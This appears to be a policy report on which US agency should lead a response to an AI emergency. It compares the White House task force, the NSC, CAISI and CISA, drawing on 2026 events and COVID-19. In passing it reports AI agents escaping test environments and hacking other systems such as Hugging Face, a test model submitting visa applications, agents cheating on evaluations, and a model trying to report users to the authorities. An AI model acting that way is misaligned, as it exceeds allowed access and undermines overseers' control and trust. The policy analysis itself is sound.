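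The announcements describe what the group will study and whom it will consult, but do not specify any power to give orders. Its leaders still warned AI companies in mid-October that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate fixes, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The White House said members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. Any leverage behind the warning has to come from the members' own agencies. Ferguson's commission can issue subpoenas, and Michael's department is a very large customer.

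The task force's most practical step so far is a reporting system for AI companies, which Michael is to build. It should give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and similar problems. A working version would at least give a company like the one in Wasil and colleagues' scenario someone to call, but it would not settle who takes charge after that. The Justice Department has since created its own task force on AI crime and enforcement, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes as the department's main channel to the White House task force.

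CISA, which coordinates security guidance across all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, is missing from the public account of the task force. Geller noticed its absence the day after the announcement. A November follow-up, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), reported experts' warnings that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, as it has promised to do. The members that the Associated Press and Ruberry list also include nobody from the Commerce Department. Absence in October may not mean much in a crisis, since FEMA had no seat on the coronavirus task force in early March 2020 and was running operations two weeks later. But an agency that is left out now and might inherit the work has had less chance to prepare for it.

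### Few people, several posts

In November, Trump chose Clayton to also head the national cyber director's office temporarily while Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). A month earlier, Clayton and the then director, Sean Cairncross, were due to co-lead the task force's working group on the companies' accord. If Cairncross's position in the group goes with the office, Clayton now holds both co-lead positions.

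The same person therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, chairs the task force and runs the White House office that drafted much of the June order. This means a worried company has fewer people to reach. But the arrangement is fragile, because it depends on one official's time and the roles will be split again once the Senate confirms Davies.

Other posts are vacant or held by someone with a second post. When Horizon wrote its guide in June, Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, and General Joshua Rudd ran both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as is usual. CISA had lost many of its staff and had its third acting director. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the software company Palantir, as its permanent head.

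### The PHP flaws in October

The next test came from outside the big laboratories. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, December 2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

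So the first to act were volunteers and private organizations, whose only authority was control of their own code and servers. Within the US government, the problem belonged most naturally to CISA, which could order civilian federal agencies to install the patches but could only advise everyone else. The Treasury's clearinghouse, due to be set up by early July, was meant for events like this, in which many people scan the same software and need to keep quiet until a fix is ready. The early leak suggests that any coordination of the disclosure was weak, whoever was doing it.

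The PHP case turned out better than people feared, but it offers little comfort. Anyone could download a fix for the PHP flaws, whereas no patch would exist for a stolen or uncontrolled model.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These were the year's closest episodes to a loss of control, though on a small scale. The FTC appears to have been the first federal body to take formal action on the companies' safety incidents. It began an investigation in the summer, before the Super Intelligence Force existed, and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that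 month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can make an AI company hand over information, a power the June order gave to no one. But its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, and it investigates after the event, sometimes for months, so it can't help decide on the night of an emergency whether to cut a data center's network connection. Stan reported that the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

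Ferguson's two positions may conflict. As a leader of the task force, he wants companies to report problems early, but as FTC chairman he is investigating two of them over safety incidents. A company's lawyer could reasonably advise it to say as little as possible until the facts are clear, and the task force has said it will not accept that delay.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations as soon as that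 month. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts this sort of testing outside the law. If they are wrong, the Commission could compel more from the two American companies on this subject than the White House's task force has shown it can. During the episode, no American agency visibly had both the technical skill to judge whether the companies' containment was sound and the power to insist on changes.

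### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the latest case, OpenAI and Anthropic came forward to tell the government that their AI research had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and state secrets. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause that research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary by Digg (December 2026), *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

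The NSA could make requests, but the companies could decline them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

Few agencies understand cryptography as well as the NSA, which acted early. But the NSA is not neutral, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a new weakness is useful to it. The reported request came from the NSA, although the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets the encryption standards for civilian federal systems and would have to manage any replacement. The June order does not cover the situation, because the new power it gives the NSA is to label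 models, and here the danger lay in a discovery.

### What the published plans contain

A search of the public documents found no named lead. The June order assigns tasks, and the memorandum from the same month defines incident response without assigning it. According to published accounts, the Super Intelligence Force is to coordinate and write a report. The National Resilience Strategy, also from June, names no lead either. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in November, describes new guidance on major risks, national preparedness and CISA's ability to respond. The guidance is advice to CISA's own staff and cannot bind other agencies.

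The 2016 cyber directive still comes closest to settling who would lead, and its three lead agencies would be in charge if someone stole a model. For a sudden jump in AI ability, mass misuse or a loss of control, the president would have to designate a lead or leave the agencies to agree on one, which they seem unlikely to do quickly. In the four episodes, the government's most visible response came from the Treasury, CISA, the FTC or the NSA, depending on which part of the problem each could already see or had some power over.

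If an AI emergency began tonight, the president would most likely choose Clayton to lead the response, since Clayton already chairs the task force and is closest to the relevant offices. But a director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and has no general power over other departments or private companies. Clayton would therefore have to ask for cooperation, much as Azar did in February 2020, though with better access to the president. The task force's February report is the White House's next scheduled opportunity to name a leader in writing.

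## The case for a White House lead

If the president is going to choose a leader once an emergency begins anyway, there is some case for putting the job in the president's own office from the start. Few writers on AI argue for this outright. The best arguments for it come from officials who worked on the pandemic and from people who expect the White House to take over whether or not it should.

### What only the president's office can do

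Departments disagree in an emergency, and somebody above them has to settle their disputes. David Smith, a senior health official at the Defense Department, told a 2022 workshop that work across agencies needs the NSC or the Domestic Policy Council, the White House forum for domestic issues, because nothing else can bring so many agencies together (National Academies, *Future Planning for the Public Health Emergency Preparedness Enterprise*, 2023). The NSC does this through layers of committees, where, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, officials from each department work through their disagreements at the lower levels, everyone with a stake gets a hearing, and the president decides what is left.

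Some decisions about AI already affect several departments. In June 2026, according to Horizon, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Such a restriction may suit the intelligence agencies, but the developer loses customers, and it could annoy allies the State Department is trying to recruit for a coalition on AI supply chains. Only the president outranks all the agencies involved.

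Chief executives also take the White House's calls. For eight months of 2026, Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, made many of them. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler", who orchestrated the departments and agencies working on AI. No law gave her power over them, but everyone knew that the chief of staff spoke for the president.

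An AI emergency could also require decisions that no agency could make alone. Christine Kosmos, a CDC official, told the same workshop that COVID-19 had stopped being a public health emergency and become an economic and supply-chain one. An AI emergency could spread in the same way. Wasil and colleagues would have the government spend the first 48 hours halting work on the dangerous model, securing its weights and gathering experts. After that, they expect the president and senior security advisers to decide what happens. The options they foresee include nationalizing AI development and seeking a treaty with China, neither of which a commerce secretary could decide on alone.

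The last argument is that presidents tend to take over large emergencies, as Trump did in 2020, so a plan that puts someone else in charge may fail just when people need it. This is a good argument for having the White House make the big decisions, but it leaves open who in the White House should make them and who should do the work.

### Three forms of White House lead

A White House lead could be the NSC and its staff, a single coordinator (usually called a "czar" in the press), or a task force of department heads.

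| | NSC and its staff | Coordinator or "czar" | Task force of department heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National Security Act of 1947 | The president's general power to hire White House staff | A presidential order, memorandum or announcement |
| Staff | Up to 200 professionals, most of them on loan from departments | A handful, often on loan | None of its own |
| Budget | Its own line, in the low tens of millions of dollars a year | A share of the White House budget | Whatever the members' departments contribute |
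| Power to direct departments | None in law | None in law | Each member directs only one department |
| Answerability to Congress | The national security adviser needs no Senate vote and by custom does not testify | The same, unless Congress creates the post by law | Congress can question members about their own departments |

Of the three, only the NSC has a permanent basis in law. The U.S. Code's *National Security Council* lists its functions as advising the president, assessing risks and making recommendations. An NSC official who calls the Treasury is therefore passing on the president's wishes, and the Treasury will act quickly only if it believes the official speaks for the president. The law also leaves much of how the council works to each president, who reorganizes it by memorandum. Trump did so on January 28 and April 4, 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The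 National Security Council* (2017). Journalists also cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the council's records, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that it is not an agency under the act.

A president can quickly appoint a czar, as Obama did for Ebola in 2014, and so give one person a single job. But the title brings no powers or money with it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI at the White House science office, told Statecraft that the office had no formal power and no control over any budget, and a new czar would start in much the same position. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), who run an institute on infrastructure security at Auburn University, argued in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* that a new post or body would achieve little "without clear objectives, authorities and accountability". Congress sometimes opposes czars as well. In 2011 it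 barred spending on four of Obama's, including those for climate and health reform.

Congress can also create a czar by law, as it did for cybersecurity. The national cyber director needs Senate confirmation, may have up to 75 staff, and by law leads joint planning for the response to major cyberattacks. But the law does not change any department head's authority. Senate confirmation makes the director answerable but also makes the post slow to fill. Sean Cairncross left in November 2026 partly to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats take over the Senate in January, according to Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

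A task force of department heads brings together the most authority, because each member can give orders to their own department. But the task force cannot order a member who disagrees to act. The 2020 coronavirus task force was helped by having the vice president in charge, whereas the Super Intelligence Force is led by an intelligence director who ranks no higher than the other members. Funding is also difficult, because a standing provision in the annual spending laws bars departments from jointly funding an interagency group that Congress has not approved.

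On paper, the NSC looks like the best of the three candidates to lead in the first hours of an AI emergency. It has a staff, a committee system and experience handling secrets. However, its current condition weakens the case for it.

### The cuts to the NSC staff

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Trump and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, set out to cut the NSC's staff of 350 by about half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. One White House official said, "We're gutting the Deep State." The law, as published on govinfo, limits the council to 200 professionals. That limit includes people on loan but not support staff, which presumably explains how the total had reached 350. NPR (2025) reported that the cuts would return the council to roughly its size at the end of Trump's first term.

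The complaint behind the cuts predates Trump. A background paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the charge that a large staff had let fairly junior people micromanage the departments. In 2016 the House proposed a cap of 100 staff, and a president who exceeded it would have had to submit the national security adviser for Senate confirmation. The Daily Signal's *Inside Trump’s Shake-Up of the National Security Council* quotes an official who called the smaller council nimbler, and reports that Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought 60 people could be enough. Sixty might be enough for a council that only prepares the president's meetings, but very few of them would be available for AI if the council also had to cover every region and every threat.

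The White House appeared to decide that it had cut the National Security Council (NSC) too far, and later in 2025 it began hiring again at Rubio's direction, according to Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025), in *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size*. The hiring did not restore the council's influence. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026), in *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, reported in June that most NSC staff were still cut off from key decisions, although Rubio was moving trusted aides into senior posts and some sources thought the council might regain some of its influence. Under Biden, State and Pentagon officials had the opposite complaint, that the NSC dominated everything.

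### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the White House has no regional staff to send. Robert Kadlec, HHS's preparedness chief in 2020, told the National Academies workshop that HHS had four to six public health staff in each region, while FEMA had several hundred. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the White House cyber director's office had a few dozen people in June 2026, had shrunk over Trump's second term, and had lost some of its AI specialists.

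Defenders of a White House lead can answer that a lead does not have to run operations. The worst episode in the NSC's history supports this, because it came from staff who did. In the 1980s, NSC staff secretly sold arms to Iran and sent the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. The commission that investigated, led by former senator John Tower, advised in 1987 that NSC staff should stay out of operations. But this reply weakens their case, because someone else then has to run the response.

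Getting the White House's attention is a harder problem. On September 29, 2026, it was unclear whether naming an AI czar was a White House priority, according to *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026). Trump announced the task force five days later. That year, the president's security staff were also dealing with a war against Iran, quarrels with NATO allies and talks on Ukraine. When Cairncross left in November, the country had just been through a nationwide halt to flights, a global Outlook outage and trouble on the NSA's classified network, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). Officials saw no sign of a coordinated attack, but a former senior cyber official told Sabin that because of constant turnover, "we have no cyber leadership team in place".

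The White House pays attention once a danger is visible, as Vance and Wiles did over Mythos. But most of the useful work comes earlier, in agreeing who calls whom and running exercises, and a busy White House puts that work off.

Recent evidence also supports the charge that politics would distort the decisions. In September 2026 Trump called for an "AI Force" to take on "doomers", people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe, and officials and executives inside and outside the government began competing to be czar, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026). A coordinator hired to rebut warnings would be badly placed to receive one. Credentials do not settle much either. Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, reportedly pushed Cairncross out for lacking them, although three years of debate had produced no agreement on what credentials an AI leader should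 have.

But an agency lead would not escape White House interference. Nancy Messonnier's warning in February 2020 came from the CDC, hundreds of miles from the White House, and the White House still took over the agency's public communications. An agency does have career scientists, records that the public can request and officials whom Congress can call to testify, so it is easier to find out afterwards that someone overruled the experts.

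### The pandemic directorate as a test of lasting expertise

The last objection is that knowledge leaves the White House with each administration. Pandemics provide a test, because the White House once built a unit to retain such knowledge. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense inside the NSC. It survived the change of president in 2017, but in May 2018, under national security adviser John Bolton, the White House merged it with the units covering arms control and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left and was not directly replaced.

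The merger became a political fight when COVID-19 arrived. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued in *The Washington Post* in March 2020 that Trump had closed the office whose job was to spot an outbreak early and push the departments into action before it spread. Timothy Morrison, who had run the merged unit, replied in the same newspaper a few days later, denying that anyone had dissolved the office. Morrison wrote that the biodefense staff had carried on and that the combined unit was stronger because people with related expertise now worked together. Bolton said global health had remained a top priority and the team had handled an Ebola outbreak in Africa well. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told a House committee that month that it would be nice if the office still existed, but would not call its loss a mistake.

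The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what was missing. Morrison has the stronger case on early warning. *The New York Times* reported in April 2020 that the NSC office tracking pandemics had intelligence on the virus in early January and within weeks was raising options such as shutting down large cities. Cameron has the stronger case on the rank needed to make departments act, since after 2018 no senior director had pandemics as a sole responsibility. Even so, a senior director could not have repaired the CDC's faulty test, and might well have lost the argument with Trump over how seriously to take the virus. The merger probably did some harm, but there is no good way to show that it changed the course of the epidemic.

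The directorate's later history is better evidence about expertise than the dispute itself. Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?*, the second Trump administration had appointed nobody to the NSC's global health directorate by the spring of 2025. Gerald Parker, whom the White House did hire to run biosecurity, left within months. Writing a unit into law did not help much either. In 2022 Congress created a separate White House pandemic office, whose duties included keeping the president informed and making sure plans existed, but its staff dwindled to almost nothing in 2025.

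A White House unit for AI might be excellent for three years and have no staff in the fourth. Expertise on frontier models also becomes outdated much faster than expertise on influenza, and AI companies would try to hire the same people.

### Deciding and operating

These objections apply mostly to the White House running the response. They are much weaker if the White House makes the few decisions that only a president can make and a named agency does everything else.

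FEMA's weeks in charge in 2020 are the closest thing to a trial of this arrangement. Peter Gaynor, its administrator, told the National Academies workshop that the "magic" was working directly with the vice president and then carrying out decisions immediately, which saved time and prevented misunderstandings. FEMA also delegated authority to its ten regional offices so that Washington did not have to decide everything. The arrangement worked tolerably well between Gaynor and the vice president, but FEMA's own staff were confused, which is a reason to write down the division of responsibilities beforehand.

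For AI, the White House could handle only a few tasks: overruling a company that refuses to stop, taking over its research, approaching a foreign government, and making public statements that will move markets. The agency would check the test results, help secure the weights, warn other developers and keep a record. It would need a written delegation from the president that other departments have already seen, or it would have to ask them for favors, as HHS did. The preparedness unit that Wasil and colleagues propose, which would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's security advisers, fits better in the agency than in the White House because the agency's career staff would stay on after an election.

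The arrangement is weakest in a fast emergency. If a model is copying itself to other machines, the agency cannot wait for a committee, so it would need standing permission to act first and explain later. A president would have to grant that permission before the emergency, but in the autumn of 2026 the White House was instead concentrating posts and authority in one man.

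## The case for the government's AI testing institute

Whichever agency handles operations in an AI emergency will need staff who can tell whether a company's warning is justified. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has more practice at this than any other civilian office in the US government. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but nearly everyone who has argued about its role used the older name.

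Many people want CAISI at the center of the government's work on AI risk, but very few have proposed that it run an emergency response. Some have deliberately proposed a smaller role for it.

### The proposal from the Center for a New American Security

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that the government make CAISI its "interagency lead for AI risks". The report, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise on frontier models. Federal bodies from CISA to the Energy Department had begun AI projects, but judging the most advanced models takes specialists, and the government has too few to spread across every department. CAISI already worked with the developers, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told it to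 evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

Testing American models before release also gives the government early warning. Cheaper, foreign and freely downloadable models usually gain a frontier model's abilities soon afterwards, so officials who know what frontier models can do have some time to prepare. That time is getting shorter. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found that recent downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

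Egan and colleagues warned that the voluntary arrangements with the companies "could end", and they wanted the White House science office and CAISI to draw up a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case that happened.

Under this proposal, CAISI would lead in a narrower sense than federal emergency plans give the word. It would be the government's chief expert, and somebody else would have to run the response. It would "complement, rather than replace" other agencies' expertise. A working group under the science office and the NSC would coordinate policy on AI and national security and keep playbooks listing the government's powers in each scenario. The group would be modeled on the Cyber Response Group, created in 2016, which meets regularly between crises and can set up an operational team when one comes, as it did for the SolarWinds breach of 2020. CISA would revise its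 incident playbooks with the companies' help, and the government would hold regular exercises with the companies.

The think tank also wanted CAISI to have $59.2 million a year, about 0.05% of the $109.1 billion privately invested in American AI in 2024. Pay is the main problem. The best-paid role in the 2025 budget request for AI evaluation at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for similar work.

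### Others who want CAISI at the center

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 memo by a policy fellow, comes closer to an emergency role. It proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with a directorate for emergency response, 80 to 150 technical staff, and a small, very secure computing cluster. The cluster needs that security because some tests require the government to hold a copy of a model's weights, which are a target for theft. The memo planned for the center to reach full strength by early 2027, but in November 2026 CAISI's budget was still the $10 million that the memo had called inadequate.

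| | Yearly budget | What it pays or would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $10 million | Voluntary testing and standards work |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | About $88 million | Testing, research and published studies |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | A technical hub for the whole government |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, emergency assessment, research and secure computers |

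In June 2026, the same week as Trump's executive order, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for CAISI to become the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". The order had given the main evaluation role to the NSA, and SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists to fill it.

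Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and found it much weaker than the headline suggests. Congress would make CAISI permanent, its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official, and the most capable models would eventually need a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI would only recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objected that this rule binds companies least when CAISI is busiest, and suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, which she thought might not be enough to meet the deadlines.

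Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive was making the same case in person that week, arguing for more testing money at the Commerce Department and against pre-release approvals. In July, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should consider CAISI's role "at the center" of it.

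By September, OpenAI had hardened its position and wanted binding national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The word "gates" suggests a move toward a tester with some power to stop a release, though OpenAI may have meant less. In the meantime, the company had disclosed that its escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic had gone further in June, proposing that the government test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, with power to block or reverse releases that fail.

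### What the two institutes have in 2026

CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since. Other staff have left too. The government doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but that budget cannot pay for many people at AI testers' salaries.

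The institute's mandate, published on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, makes it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models and works on standards. It also represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The mandate does not cover responding to incidents, and because the institute is restricted to unclassified work, it needs other agencies for the most sensitive weapons questions.

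The institute's access to unreleased models comes from agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed under Biden. Egan and colleagues report that government testers found weaknesses in both companies' defenses against jailbreaks and helped Anthropic improve its wider security. The documents Google and xAI published with their leading models in 2025 did not mention sharing information with the government. Trump's June order called for a voluntary testing framework that was supposed to make this cooperation more regular, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finished the framework in August without releasing it.

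CAISI used to publish more. In September 2025 it found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models were more expensive and easier to attack than American ones, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports on AI systems had stopped.

One result of its work did appear in October, though a private company published it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The data company Scale AI built the test under a research agreement with CAISI and ran it on about 30 models. The best models answered about 67% correctly, and they usually answered even when they had identified a question as risky. The test is useful, and keeping its questions secret stops developers from training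 on them. But the partners had announced the agreement in February 2025, twenty months earlier. Good tests take too long to build once an emergency has begun, so the response would depend on how many already exist.

The British institute is better equipped in most respects. In May, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. Its testing has found many weaknesses in those companies' models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It still publishes research, including a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and it has an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind.

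However, in July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department the institute belonged to. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such reorganizations take a year and that "12 months is an eternity in AI".

### The disease-control agency's problem

The CDC in 2020 had most of the government's knowledge of the disease but no power over other departments, and it lost its standing within weeks. CAISI would start from a weaker position. The CDC had a staff of thousands, and a law named its parent department leader of the medical response. No law gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, such a role for AI. CAISI also has no statute of its own, although members of both chambers have introduced bills to provide one. Until one passes, a commerce secretary could reorganize or close CAISI without asking Congress.

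CAISI also lacks the means to run an emergency response. HHS had an operations center in 2020 and still had to move its task forces to FEMA's. CAISI's public documents describe no operations center or duty officer, and it has no regional staff. An AI company with an overnight emergency would probably do better to call someone it already knew there.

The CDC's trouble began with a faulty test, and CAISI is at least as likely to get its first big call wrong. The CDC was using a standard technique on a virus whose genome scientists had already published, whereas, as Khan notes, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI systems can speed up their own improvement. CAISI's researchers have also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. A mistake could clear a dangerous model or halt a harmless one at enormous cost to its developer, and either would give the president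 a ready excuse to give the job to someone else.

CAISI was also silenced before any emergency, whereas the White House took control of the CDC's public statements after the COVID-19 emergency had begun. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring it prominence and money. That is possible, but an informal arrangement gives CAISI no right to be heard and no protection if its findings are unwelcome.

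The comparison also flatters CAISI, which can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### Lending the expertise

Supporters of CAISI can accept all this and reply that experts don't need to be in charge. In 2020, South Korea's disease-control agency did its job under the prime minister, and HHS experts did theirs under FEMA.

Britain has started sharing its institute's expertise with other parts of government before any emergency. In September 2026, the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The AI minister now has a post in the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet. The institute's directors can evidently approach the prime minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did that November in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy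 Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists memo contains the most developed American version. By law, CAISI's director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the NSC. The director could put a warning into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call an emergency meeting of the NSC's senior committees. CAISI could then raise an alarm but not give orders, and it would bypass the layers of the Commerce Department that now separate its testers from the president. Of all the proposals for CAISI, this one does most to fix the weakness that hurt the CDC, because an aide could not easily bury a warning that the director had a legal right to deliver in person.

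CAISI may also have too few people to lend. If AI ability jumped suddenly, the lead agency would want CAISI's staff to repeat the company's tests, advise the White House and warn other developers, all on the same day. CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent head, so it may be able to do only one of those jobs.

### Testing by consent and giving orders

The other reply is that Congress could give CAISI the authority it lacks. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that the White House study whether CAISI needs guaranteed access to models and the power to demand evidence, as the National Transportation Safety Board can when it investigates plane crashes. That board can only recommend changes, while the FAA can ground an aircraft. Anthropic's proposal is closer to the FAA. Building either kind of institution for AI would take years, and Khan warns that the measurements everything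 else depends on will probably come last.

Some people worry that a tester with power to give orders would lose its access to AI models, but this is a problem only for unreleased ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results, sets standards and can order recalls, and it keeps its access because it can buy a car like anyone else. CAISI can likewise test any model that is already on sale or free to download, and it needed no permission from DeepSeek to test its models. Losing access to unreleased models would still matter, because a sudden jump in ability, and perhaps a loss of control, would begin there.

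Some evidence suggests that companies would pull back from government testing. Egan and colleagues report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks because the results could expose it to liability or regulation, even though CAISI had no power to punish anybody at the time. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the authorities, although later tests found similar behavior in rivals' models. After seeing this, a company would have good reason to bring in its models later, or bring in fewer, if its tester could shut a project down.

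Companies also have substantial reasons to stay. They get free, expert help finding flaws. OpenAI wants consistent federal testing because, as Lehane explains, it would get the most capable models to government and other trusted customers sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for some kind of compulsory testing, so they are unlikely to leave over it. The companies most likely to leave are those with weaker ties, and the government would also know the least about them.

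Britain's AI Security Institute can recommend fixes but not impose them, and it has wide access. This is consistent with companies giving more access to testers who cannot penalize them. But the institute has never had the power to impose fixes, so nobody knows how much access it would lose by gaining it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The European Commission's power to evaluate models is too recent to show whether it has made companies more guarded.

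Emergency duties would therefore probably reduce CAISI's access for as long as that access is voluntary. Having another body give the orders would help only a little, since the companies would know that it would see CAISI's test results. A law requiring developers to submit their most capable models would remove most of the problem, but it could not make their staff speak openly. Much of the best early warning comes from engineers mentioning that a model behaved oddly, and they say such things less freely to an office that can halt their work. Congress could limit that loss by keeping what staff volunteer in routine testing out of enforcement cases. Similarly, American pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the FAA generally does not use them to punish anyone.

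## The case for a cybersecurity, energy or defense agency

CAISI would need a statute and years of hiring before it could run an emergency response. CISA, the NSA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department (which includes the NSA) are larger and already have staff on duty at night, secure communications and some power to give orders.

| | What it would bring | Whom it can order to act today |
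|---|---|---|
| CISA | A 24-hour operations center, advisers in ten regions, links to infrastructure operators | Civilian federal agencies |
| NSA | Codebreakers, AI testers, foreign intelligence | Operators of classified and military networks |
| Energy Department | 17 national laboratories, secret computing, nuclear response teams | Power companies, in a grid emergency |
| Defense Department | Money, transport, contracting staff, Cyber Command | Its own forces |

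The right-hand column contains no AI companies.

### CISA

Of the four, CISA is the most like a conventional emergency agency. It coordinates security across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as power, water and banking, and directly oversees eight of them. It also has some practice with AI. According to its page on artificial intelligence, it ran the first federal exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024.

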